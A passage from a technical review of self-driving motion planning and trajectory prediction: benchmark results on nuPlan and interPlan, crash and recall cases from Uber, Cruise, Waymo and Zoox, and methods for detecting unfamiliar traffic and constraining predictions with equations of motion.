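PDM-Closed scores highly on ordinary nuPlan scenarios even though it cannot change lanes, which means those scenarios rarely require lane changes. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder benchmark, interPlan, by adding obstacles, pedestrians or new destinations to nuPlan recordings. It has ten scenarios for each of eight types, including construction zones, accident sites, jaywalkers and lane changes at three traffic densities. Some simulated drivers brake as soon as the self-driving car enters their lane, while assertive ones react only once it has fully merged. The learned planners tested on interPlan had trained only on ordinary nuPlan data.

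| Planner | Kind | Val14 score | interPlan score | Score with jaywalkers | Reached the goal lane | Lane-change runs without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 92 | 42 | 48 | 0% | 100% |
| IDM | Rule-based | 77 | 31 | 66 | 0% | 100% |
| IDM with MOBIL | Rule-based | 75 | 31 | 66 | 52% | 80% |
| DTPP | Learned | 73 | 25 | 44 | 33% | 93% |
| GameFormer | Learned | 75 | 11 | 48 | 30% | 87% |
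| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 4 | 0 | 30% | 47% |

IDM, the Intelligent Driver Model, is a car-following formula of the same form as the one in Schulz and colleagues' Bayesian network. In the lane-change scenarios, IDM scored 61 and PDM-Closed scored 62, although neither ever reached the goal lane. The benchmark also gives points for safe and comfortable driving in the wrong lane, which explains part of the rule-based planners' lead.

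MOBIL is a set of rules that lets IDM change lanes when the surrounding traffic permits it. It reached the goal lane most often, but it also had collisions. Some happened because its hand-written rules assume that a vehicle approaching from behind will brake, which an assertive driver does not do. Few such failures of hand-crafted interaction models have been documented in closed loop.

PDM-Closed's result with jaywalkers, which was worse than plain IDM's, has a different cause. The planner compares possible speeds over only the next two seconds, and in two scenarios the collision was already unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within that window.

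The learned planners often failed in more basic ways, by leaving the road or stopping for no reason. Hallgarten and colleagues found that the planners with the lowest scores output a path directly instead of choosing from a set of drivable ones. With only ten scenarios of each type, one success or failure can change a planner's score for that type by up to 10 points, but no planner came close to its score on ordinary traffic.

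### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Learned planners have since caught up on ordinary scenarios. *CaRL* (2025), a planner trained by reinforcement learning, scored only one or two points below PDM-Closed. The learned planners *FlowDrive* (2025) and *ExecDiffuser* (2026) also narrowed the gap on interPlan. In the table, "replayed traffic" moves exactly as recorded, and drivers in "reactive traffic" follow the IDM formula.

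| Planner | Kind | Val14, replayed traffic | Val14, reactive traffic | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 92.8 | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 89.9 | 82.4 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 91.2 | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| CaRL | Learned | 91.3 | 90.6 | not given |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned | not given | 93.8 | not given |
| ExecDiffuser | Learned | not given | 87.1 | 38.4 |
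| FlowDrive with hand-written refinement | Combined | 94.8 | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | Combined | 95.6 | 94.2 | 54.1 |

ExecDiffuser averages 85.6 across six nuPlan tests, compared with 84.5 for PDM-Closed. Planners that combine learned and rule-based parts score highest on both nuPlan and interPlan, but the top score on interPlan is still little more than half the available points.

PDM-Closed's low interPlan score shouldn't count against rule-based planners in general. *RAD-LAD* (2026) argues that benchmarks of rare scenarios partly measure the limits of PDM-Closed's fixed choice of route. The paper's newer rule-based planner can replan the route and does significantly better. Scores from different papers may also not be comparable. *G2DP* (2026) gives Diffusion Planner 52.9 on interPlan, more than twice the figure above. Some papers use a larger version of the benchmark. *Flow Matching-Based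 Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025), for example, used 335 scenarios instead of 80.

On a selection of hard nuPlan scenarios, Diffusion Planner scores higher than PDM-Closed with replayed traffic (76.0 to 65.1) but lower with IDM drivers (69.2 to 75.2). *GRID-Planner* (2026), another learned planner, reached 71.2 with IDM drivers, also below PDM-Closed.

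*CaRL* offers the explanation that planners trained to imitate recorded drivers have trouble adapting to IDM drivers, so the simulated traffic is itself unfamiliar to them. PDM-Closed has an advantage because it chooses its speeds with the same IDM formula that moves the cars around it.

### The simulated drivers are interaction models too

An IDM driver follows the center line of its lane and reacts to whatever is directly ahead. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Planners Meet Reality* that such a driver cannot react to vehicles in adjacent lanes, which can hide a planner's weaknesses. Some failures in these simulations are not caused by the planner. Hallgarten and colleagues examined the 51 Val14 scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. They traced 20 of the low scores to simulation faults, such as a start too close to an obstacle, and another eight to unsafe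 driving by IDM drivers, such as running a red light.

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced IDM with a neural network for the vehicles that interact most closely with the ego vehicle, while the other vehicles replayed their recorded motion. This change reversed the ranking on the hard scenarios.

| Planner | Kind | Score with IDM drivers | Score with learned drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
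| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| IDM | Rule-based | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PlanTF | Learned | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| Replay of the recorded driver | None | 68.8 | 85.9 |

On randomly chosen scenarios, PDM-Closed still outscored Diffusion Planner, 90.6 to 88.5. Peng and colleagues conclude that learned drivers make the test fairer, and by several measures their simulated traffic did resemble real traffic more closely than IDM's. But the last row is a reason for caution. A replayed ego vehicle responds to nothing, so its gain of 17 points must come from the traffic around it, which evidently fits the recorded driver's path better than IDM traffic does. Planners trained to imitate the recorded driver also benefit from such traffic, whether or not they interact well. Hagedorn and colleagues, who also used learned drivers, found that scores with IDM drivers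 tend to be too high, by an amount that varies between planners.

The scoring can also favor imitation. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested a rule-based controller on 150 Waymo scenarios. Its average score on 16 safety and traffic rules differed from the recorded human drivers' by only 0.04 percentage points, but it scored 10 points worse on two measures that compare the car's path with the recorded one. A benchmark that adds all these scores together penalizes a planner for taking a different but equally good path.

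Simulation also usually gives the planner every road user's exact position, which no sensor can provide. The choice of simulated driver limits which prediction errors can appear. *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes the three usual kinds: replayed, rule-based and learned. A rule-based driver that follows the IDM formula never leaves its lane, so the cut-in at 10 m/s in the opening example cannot happen. A replayed driver can cut in, but will do so even if the ego vehicle has moved into the gap. A learned driver can cut in or hold back, but it has learned both from recordings, in which drivers who fail to look are rare. Such drivers may also be rare in the training data of the planner's predictor, and a good score in this simulation would not reveal that.

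## Crashes, recalls and investigations of deployed vehicles

Self-driving cars on public roads encounter drivers who speed, look away or ignore lane markings, which simulated drivers rarely do. In at least six cases since 2018, investigators or the companies themselves have partly blamed a wrong prediction. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian and another injured two people.

Most of the details come from recall reports, in which a manufacturer describes a defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, and gives its own account of the cause. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update, which the company has often installed before filing the report. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also independently investigated the fatal crash.

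### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software predicted in the last seconds. The car was traveling at about 45 mph (20 m/s), and its radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from more than 100 m away.

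The software classified each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and gave it a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. It then used the goal and the object's earlier positions to generate possible paths. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the software could use their speed to predict a crossing if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's earlier positions.

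| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
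| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

None of these forecasts showed her crossing the road. The design did not account for jaywalking, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The software kept changing its classification of her, which made it repeatedly lose the record of her movement. A constant-velocity forecast based on that record would probably have placed her in the car's path.

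The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 22 m away. It was designed to brake at no more than 7 m/s² and to increase braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so reaching full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds. It also delayed emergency braking by one second, because Uber was worried about false alarms, and would not brake hard just to make a crash less severe. Stopping from the car's speed within the braking limits takes about 42 m, so a correct forecast 2.6 seconds before the impact, with about 50 m left, would have been early enough.

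According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the operator in the driver's seat was looking down toward her phone and failed to monitor the road. In a separate finding, the NTSB said Uber had not adequately managed the risk from the system's inability to classify the pedestrian and predict her path. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and to apply the maximum allowed braking even when it cannot prevent a collision.

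Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, so the road was familiar. Designers chose the classes, the goals and the rule about earlier positions, so this part of the predictor was hand-crafted, whatever method generated the paths. It failed much as a closed list of maneuvers does, because the options for a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object apparently did not include walking across the road.

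### A speeding car in the turn lane

On June 3, 2022, a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, was turning left across oncoming traffic in San Francisco. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) describes an oncoming car traveling at about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. Cruise's software predicted that this car would turn right into the street the Cruise car was entering, and braked hard to avoid a head-on collision. The other car instead left the turn lane, went straight and hit the Cruise car's right rear side. *GM startup Cruise recalls and revises self-driving software after crash* (Shepardson, 2022) reports that the crash injured two people.

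The lane was good evidence that the car would turn right, but it was approaching at 18 m/s and would have had to brake hard first. On a dry road, a car can take a corner with a radius of 10 m at no more than about 8 m/s. The Bayesian network that Schulz and colleagues designed for intersections uses speed in this way to weigh one route against another. The recall report does not describe the type of model Cruise used, so it is unclear from the report whether Cruise's software did something similar and still favored the turn.

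Cruise argues that the software took the less serious of two risks, and it cites a police report that found the other driver mostly at fault. But Cruise concedes in its description of the safety risk that the software may not have correctly predicted the other car's sudden change of path. The report does not establish whether that driver swerved because the Cruise car had stopped in the intersection. If so, the predictor also failed to anticipate how the driver would respond to the Cruise car.

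Cruise first disabled such left turns and shrank its service area. On July 6 it updated the software in all 80 cars. It concluded that the new version would have planned a path that avoided the crash.

### Vehicles made of two parts

Cruise's next prediction recall concerned an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), a San Francisco bus pulled out of a stop in front of a Cruise car on March 23, 2023. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid its front section from the car's sensors. When the bus then slowed, the software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it, so the car braked too late and hit the back of the bus.

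According to Cruise's explanation, reported by The Robot Report, the software treated the bus as connected sections and predicted that the rear would follow the path it forecast for the front. This is a sensible way to forecast a turning bus, because the front section leads. In this case, though, the front was out of the sensors' view, so the forecast for the visible rear section depended on a guess about the front. The software gave too little weight to the measurement that the rear was already slowing down.

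A January 2023 software release had introduced the fault, and Cruise corrected it in all 300 cars within two days of the crash. The recall report does not specify whether engineers wrote the software's link between the two sections or a network learned it.

A similar dependence caused Waymo's software to fail in Phoenix on December 11, 2023. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight ahead in a center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane clipped the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both contacts were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

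Waymo attributes the collisions to an incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion but does not say what the software predicted. In ordinary recordings, vehicles nearly always move in the direction they point, and a trailer nearly always follows the vehicle in front of it. The pickup did neither, so a predictor that relied on either pattern, whether written as an equation or learned from data, would have forecast the wrong path.

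The second collision also shows that cars with the same software tend to misjudge an odd vehicle in the same way, whereas one human driver may misjudge it and the next may not. Waymo updated all 444 affected cars between December 20 and January 12.

### A driver who stopped to yield

On April 8, 2025, an unoccupied robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, was driving in Las Vegas when a car crept toward its lane from the side. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the robotaxi predicted the car would continue, so it slowed and steered right. The car stopped instead to let the robotaxi pass, and the two collided. Nobody was hurt.

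Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes the fault as an "inaccurately confident prediction" that a car edging out of a driveway would enter the robotaxi's lane. The prediction's confidence can affect which maneuver the planner chooses. Suppose the planner can either brake, which is safe whatever the other car does, or steer to pass behind it, which is safe only if the car keeps moving. If the predictor gives a 99% probability that the car will keep moving, steering appears nearly risk-free. If it gives 70%, which might be more realistic for a car creeping forward, a well-designed planner brakes.

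The other driver's decision also depended on the robotaxi. A driver creeping out of a driveway is usually checking whether the road is clear, and stops when something approaches at speed. A predictor that ignores the self-driving car cannot represent this dependence. Zoox does not say whether its predictor ignored the robotaxi.

Zoox stopped all its driverless cars, found through simulation that the fault occurred only above 40 mph, and resumed service in lower-speed areas two days after the crash. Speed may matter because a faster car has less room for correction. Braking to a stop at 7 m/s² takes 23 m from 40 mph and 13 m from 30 mph. By April 17, Zoox had updated all 270 recalled vehicles.

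### School buses after a software update

The latest recall that cites prediction involved no collision. In the United States, drivers must wait for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped or slowed for such a bus sometimes moved off too early.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a conflict between two aims. The cars were supposed to wait for school buses but also keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. If the software determined that a waiting car was blocking the bus, the car drove on. Earlier versions had the same feature without this effect, but a later release changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users, and it then wrongly determined that the car was in the way. Presumably it predicted that the bus was about to move or that its driver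 wanted to.

Waymo counted 12 traffic citations related to this behavior. An NHTSA letter from Topka, head of the agency's defects office, mentions 19 documented cases in Austin alone of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, though not necessarily for the same reason. Waymo installed a correction in its 3,067 cars in November 2025. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a year later NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked, because most of the violations occurred after Waymo said it had deployed it.

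### Which kinds of unfamiliar traffic

The six cases only partly match the three kinds of unfamiliar traffic. The table's last column shows whether one road user's effect on another mattered to the forecast.

| Case | Kind of unfamiliar traffic | Dependence that mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Behavior that the design left out | None |
| Cruise, left turn | Behavior that breaks the lane rules | Possibly the other driver's response to the Cruise car |
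| Cruise, bus | New arrangement of familiar events | Rear section of the bus on the front section |
| Waymo, towed pickup | Unforeseen kind of agent | Pickup on the tow truck |
| Zoox, driveway | New arrangement, though a mild one | Other driver on the robotaxi |
| Waymo, school buses | None | Bus on the Waymo car, as the software saw it |

All six cases happened where the company was already testing or carrying passengers, whereas the accuracy tests on other roads focus on moves to new places. The reason may be that companies are careful about new cities. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes Waymo's expansion as a series of steps that includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads.

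The school-bus case involved a changed predictor in familiar traffic, since stopped school buses are common and the law on them is clear. A new software release also introduced the fault behind the Cruise bus crash. A good record with one version of the software is therefore limited evidence of how the next will perform, even on the same streets.

Only the Zoox crash clearly involved the way one driver responds to another. The recall reports also do not specify whether the faulty component was hand-crafted or learned. The Tempe investigation did identify a hand-written part, but that part concerned a single road user's goal, not interaction.

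### Closed freeway lanes and hand signals in 2026

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in April 2026 in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones on freeways in Phoenix. On May 18, seven cars drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said the software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or put more weight on avoiding other freeway hazards.

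Waymo took its cars off the affected freeways, improved the recognition of construction zones and gave these zones higher priority over other hazards. The new software also slows the car when it may be in such a zone. Freeway service began to resume on June 25, but cars entered closed lanes eight more times between October 1 and November 6. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo updated its software on November 6 to reduce such entries, and that a few days later three cars entered lanes closed for construction.

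Another Waymo car tried to get past a traffic break on Highway 280 in San Francisco. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police cars create a traffic break by weaving slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, which holds back traffic while somebody clears debris or an accident farther ahead. The Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Hogan had been confused on first encountering a traffic break, but slowed down and stayed behind the police.

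California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones and an imminent hazard to the public. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market where it offered them. This was its second halt of the year in California, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

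On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed lanes and had no permanent remedy yet, so the cars stayed off freeways. The other concerned intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that in the collision that led to this recall, a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but then something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had completed the software update for this fault on November 6.

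These events show that Waymo's cars can fail in unfamiliar situations, particularly where cones, police cars or hand signals override the usual rules. Nobody has shown that the cars failed to predict what other road users would do. A wrong forecast may have contributed, for example if the "other freeway hazards" were cars that the software expected to move into the Waymo car's lane, but Waymo has not said so. NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. That crash can't be counted as a prediction failure either, unless the investigators find that it was.

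In the design Waymo presented in 2026, the same decoder outputs the forecasts for other road users and the car's own driving actions. If a car with this design drives into a closed lane, engineers may find it hard to tell whether the forecast or the choice of path was at fault, so future reports may not settle such questions.

### Crash rates

The individual cases come from fleets that drive a great deal. Waymo's recalls concern faults in a fleet that, the company reports, is involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the same distance, a figure cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The figure does not apply to Uber's 2018 test car, a development vehicle that relied on a human operator to step in.

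An average over all driving can hide poor performance in rare situations. Suppose that human drivers have the same crash rate everywhere, and that one mile in a thousand is unfamiliar to a robotaxi. If the robotaxi has 96% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in ordinary traffic but ten times as many on the unfamiliar miles, it still has 95% fewer overall. The unfamiliar miles would account for a fifth of its serious crashes, so improving its performance there would be well worth the effort.

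Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't result in a crash. Waymo reported no collisions in the closed-lane events of October and November, or in the school-bus cases behind its 2025 recall, so these events don't affect the crash rate, although they put construction workers and children at risk.

### How often, and compared with what

Only one of the recall reports on prediction gives a figure that can be used to estimate how often the error occurs. Cruise counted one such crash in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across oncoming traffic, or about eight per million. Because this estimate is based on a single crash, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.2 to 45 per million. The number of recalled vehicles can't be used to estimate the rate, because it reflects the size of the fleet that used the software.

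The count also includes only crashes, and the software may have made the same wrong prediction many times when no other car was close enough for it to matter. Some prediction errors would be recorded as another driver's mistake, such as when a robotaxi brakes for a predicted cut-in that doesn't happen and a human driver hits it from behind. The NTSB found that in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and that another vehicle hit the test car from behind in 25 of them. Any of those 25 could have begun with a needless stop, but the count alone isn't enough to tell which did.

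The reports also do not test how a different kind of predictor would have handled the same scene. The closest thing to such a test is a simulation Volvo ran after the Tempe crash. Uber's car was a Volvo with a factory-installed emergency braking system, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's walk, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. That system reacts to somebody on a collision course and does not forecast maneuvers, so the result is better evidence of the value of a simple backup than of the merits of either family of interaction model.

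Researchers could compare the two families in a similar way, by running a cost-function model and a neural network on the sensor recordings from the Las Vegas crash and checking how much probability each gives to the other car stopping. But one such scene would not make a fair comparison, because it is on record only because Zoox's predictor failed in it, and almost any other predictor has a good chance of looking better there. The comparison would leave out scenes where Zoox's predictor worked and the other would have failed, since those never led to a recall.

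## Tests of warning signals and combined models

Researchers have used recordings and simulations to test two kinds of remedy for wrong forecasts. Warning signals can detect that a network's forecasts have become unreliable, though they respond late or raise many false alarms. Networks that include equations of vehicle motion avoid predicting most physically impossible paths, and one was more accurate than its competitors in new cities. But the equations don't reveal what a driver intends. Worst-case safety rules make knowing this less important, although someone must decide how bad a case the rules should assume.

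### A running sum of prediction errors

A single large error is weak evidence that traffic has become unfamiliar, because even a good predictor makes one occasionally. A run of fairly large errors is stronger evidence. Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, combine the errors with CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), a standard method for detecting changes in a series of measurements. The program keeps a score W, which starts at zero, and updates it with each new error e:

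W_t = max(0, W_t₋₁ + ln[g(e_t) / f(e_t)])

Here f is the distribution of errors in familiar traffic and g the distribution in unfamiliar traffic. An error more typical of unfamiliar traffic than of familiar traffic raises the score W. The score can't fall below zero, so a long stretch of good forecasts doesn't delay a later alarm. The program raises the alarm when W reaches a threshold b.

Suppose errors average 2 m in familiar traffic and 3 m in unfamiliar traffic, and are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 m in both. Each error e then adds e − 2.5 to the score. In the run below, b is 3 and the traffic becomes unfamiliar after the third step.

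| Step | Traffic | Error (m) | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Familiar | 1.8 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | Familiar | 2.9 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | Familiar | 2.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | Unfamiliar | 3.4 | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | Unfamiliar | 2.8 | +0.3 | 1.2 |
| 6 | Unfamiliar | 3.7 | +1.2 | 2.4 |
| 7 | Unfamiliar | 3.3 | +0.8 | 3.2 (alarm) |

The alarm comes with the fourth error after the change, but a threshold of b = 3 is too low for a real car. The guaranteed average time between false alarms is only e^b steps, which is 20 steps here, or 4 seconds at five steps a second. To guarantee no more than one false alarm an hour on average, b has to be about 9.8. The average delay is roughly b divided by the average increase per step after the change. That increase is 0.5 in this example, so the alarm would take about 20 steps, or 4 seconds. The delay is longer when the two distributions are harder to tell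 apart. On one set of city recordings, Guo and colleagues measured an average increase of only 0.20, and the same threshold would then take about 48 steps to reach.

The program also has to wait 5 seconds to compute the average error of a 5-second forecast, because only then is the other car's true path known. The calculated delays leave out this wait because the formulas date each error to when the forecast was made. Engineers could shorten the wait by using only the first second of each forecast, but errors over one second are small and give a weaker signal.

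A warning based on prediction errors therefore comes after the predictor has begun to fail. In the earlier example of a car cutting in, a three-second delay quadrupled the braking needed to avoid contact, so a warning of this kind would probably come too late. These warnings are better suited to changes that last for minutes, such as snow or an unfamiliar district.

### Low-error and high-error conditions

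Errors also rise in familiar traffic when the car leaves a quiet freeway for a busy downtown. A warning threshold low enough for the freeway would raise false alarms downtown, while a higher one would respond slowly on the freeway. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) found that errors in familiar traffic fall into a low-error mode and a high-error mode. The high-error mode accounted for 6% to 42% of errors, depending on the predictor and the dataset.

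Their mode-aware CUSUM assigns each error to the more probable mode, then updates a separate score for that mode, using the mode's own error distribution in place of f. It compares the score with a threshold that adapts to how much recent errors in that mode have varied. A 3 m error might add a lot to the low-error score but little to the high-error one.

Guo and Su compared this method with ordinary CUSUM on artificial sequences and averaged the results over 5,000 runs. They varied how the modes alternate in familiar traffic.

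| How the modes alternate | Delay, ordinary (steps) | Delay, mode-aware (steps) | Steps between false alarms, ordinary | Steps between false alarms, mode-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly ever | 12.3 | 11.8 | 2,800 | 3,000 |
| At random at each step | 13.8 | 12.9 | 1,800 | 2,600 |
| Depending on the previous mode | 18.7 | 11.2 | 1,200 | 2,200 |
| In an arbitrary pattern | 17.2 | 12.0 | 1,300 | 2,500 |

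In the last two rows, which are closest to real driving, the mode-aware version reduced both the delay and the number of false alarms. At five steps a second, the delay in the third row is 2.2 seconds, and a car that slowed down at every alarm would do so needlessly about eight times an hour.

These figures assume that the program is given the distribution of errors in unfamiliar traffic, which engineers rarely know. In another test, the delay was 8.2 steps with this distribution and 12.4 steps without it. Both cases had about one false alarm every 29 steps, so these delays aren't comparable with those in the table. Guo and Su also measured precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Averaged over different thresholds, it was only about 11% for one predictor and 20% for another, although this was more than twice the precision of ordinary CUSUM.

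The unfamiliar traffic in these tests was artificial too, since Guo and Su made it by adversarially altering recorded tracks. This gave them an exact starting time for measuring the delay, but also ensured that prediction errors would rise. Real unfamiliar traffic may raise errors more gradually, or only for one car in the scene.

A follow-up, *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026), monitors a neural network by modeling its errors with a two-state HMM, a type of model that engineers once used to predict traffic. The program compares pairs of successive errors with pairs from familiar traffic, and needs no assumption about errors in unfamiliar traffic. In one comparison with similar false-alarm rates, it took 17.5 steps to raise an alarm, compared with 26.9 for the mode-aware version. But the printed algorithm checks for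 an alarm only after every 50 errors, which is hard to reconcile with a 17.5-step delay. The paper briefly mentions a sliding window, which may explain the discrepancy.

### Forecasting what the car has already observed

*Forecasting the Past* describes a detector that splits a vehicle's observed track in half and has a network forecast the second half from the first. The second half has already been observed, so the detector can check the forecast immediately.

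The size of this error was almost useless as a warning. The program instead computes the gradient of the error, which measures how much the error would change if the numbers entering the network's last layer changed slightly.

The main test used recordings from cities and weather conditions absent from the training data. It measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. The gradient reached 71.0%, compared with 51.0% for the error itself and 56.8% for the best earlier method. The gradient is clearly better than both but still a weak warning signal. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 80% of unfamiliar scenes also flags about half of the familiar ones.

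When the researchers removed turns or fast driving from the training data, AUROC was between 70% and 79%. But the unfamiliar scenes often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the reverse of the result for new cities. The paper attributes this to unstable training. An alarm triggered by large gradients could miss such scenes.

The detector did much better in a simple driving simulator. The researchers scored 1,000 safe runs and 1,000 runs that ended in a collision, using the score from one second before impact for the collisions. AUROC was 96% at intersections and roundabouts and 99.9% in merges. However, vehicles are already close together a second before impact, and the researchers didn't compare the detector with a simple check of distance and closing speed. The warning also leaves little time to brake. A car traveling at 15 m/s is 15 m from a stationary obstacle one second before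 hitting it, but needs 16 m to stop when braking at 7 m/s².

### Networks with equations of motion

Engineers can also restrict what a network is able to predict, so that it doesn't forecast impossible movements such as a car sliding sideways. Cui, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions*, had a network at Uber output an acceleration a and a steering angle γ for every tenth of a second instead of a position. The program limits these to 8 m/s² and 45°, then moves the car forward with the equations

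change in x = v cos(ψ + β) Δt

change in y = v sin(ψ + β) Δt

change in ψ = (v / l_r) sin β Δt

change in v = a Δt

where v is the speed, ψ the heading and Δt the time step. The angle β between the car's heading and its direction of travel satisfies tan β = l_r tan γ / (l_f + l_r), and l_f and l_r are the distances from the car's center to its front and rear axles. Training still compares predicted positions with recorded ones, so nobody has to label accelerations or steering angles.

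Cui and colleagues tested this on 240 hours of driving in several US cities. They counted a path as impossible if it contained a turn tighter than the car can make, which for a midsize car means a radius below about 3 m.

| Predictor | Position error at 6 s (m) | Heading error at 6 s | Impossible paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations of motion alone | 10.58 | 18.9° | 0% |
| Network alone | 4.25 | 7.7° | 26.0% |
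| Network with equations of motion | 4.21 | 4.9° | 0% |

The equations removed all the impossible paths and greatly improved the predicted headings, which a planner needs to work out which part of the road a car will cover. But the equations barely changed the position error, which suggests that most of it came from forecasting movements that were possible but wrong.

The guarantee is also limited because the equations assume that the tires never slip. At 10 m/s, the maximum steering angle gives a sideways acceleration of about 32 m/s², several times what ordinary tires can provide. The network is unlikely to predict such a turn after training on real driving, but the limits on steering and acceleration don't rule it out.

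### Physics in unfamiliar cities

*A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* tests whether such equations help in new places. Its network learns the rates of turning and acceleration from data and uses them in a simpler version of the equations to draft six paths. Attention layers then adjust the drafts to the map and the surrounding traffic. Because a learned layer produces the final paths, the equations don't guarantee that a car could drive them.

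Training also discourages the network from learning the peculiarities of one city. The program replaces half of the numbers that describe the map with random ones and penalizes the network if its forecast changes. This encourages the network to rely on the other half, which should come to represent features that roads in different cities share.

The researchers trained the network in Pittsburgh and tested it on nuScenes recordings from Boston and Singapore. In a second test, they trained it on Waymo data from six cities and tested it on nuPlan data from four others. Wayformer, a general-purpose network, had the lowest average error among the competitors in both tests.

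| Test | minADE, physics-guided (m) | minADE, Wayformer (m) | Miss rate, physics-guided | Miss rate, Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh to nuScenes | 0.897 | 1.036 | 39.8% | 46.9% |
| Waymo to nuPlan | 0.720 | 0.745 | 31.5% | 31.7% |

The advantage in average error was 13% after training in one city but only 3% after training in six. The Waymo training set was not much larger (about 49,000 scenes against 35,000), but it had more turns and more varied roads. Built-in physics may help most when training data are limited, though the two tests also used different scenes.

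In the first test, removing the physics component raised the average error from 0.85 m to 1.01 m. Removing the safeguard for map features instead raised it to 1.03 m, so physics accounts for only part of the improvement. Even with six guesses per case, the full network missed the true end point by more than 2 m in about 40% of the nuScenes cases.

Equations of motion usually can't predict which way a driver will go, because turning left, turning right and stopping are all physically possible. They help to infer intention only when they rule out a maneuver, such as a sharp right turn at 18 m/s.

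### A Bayesian network with a learned part

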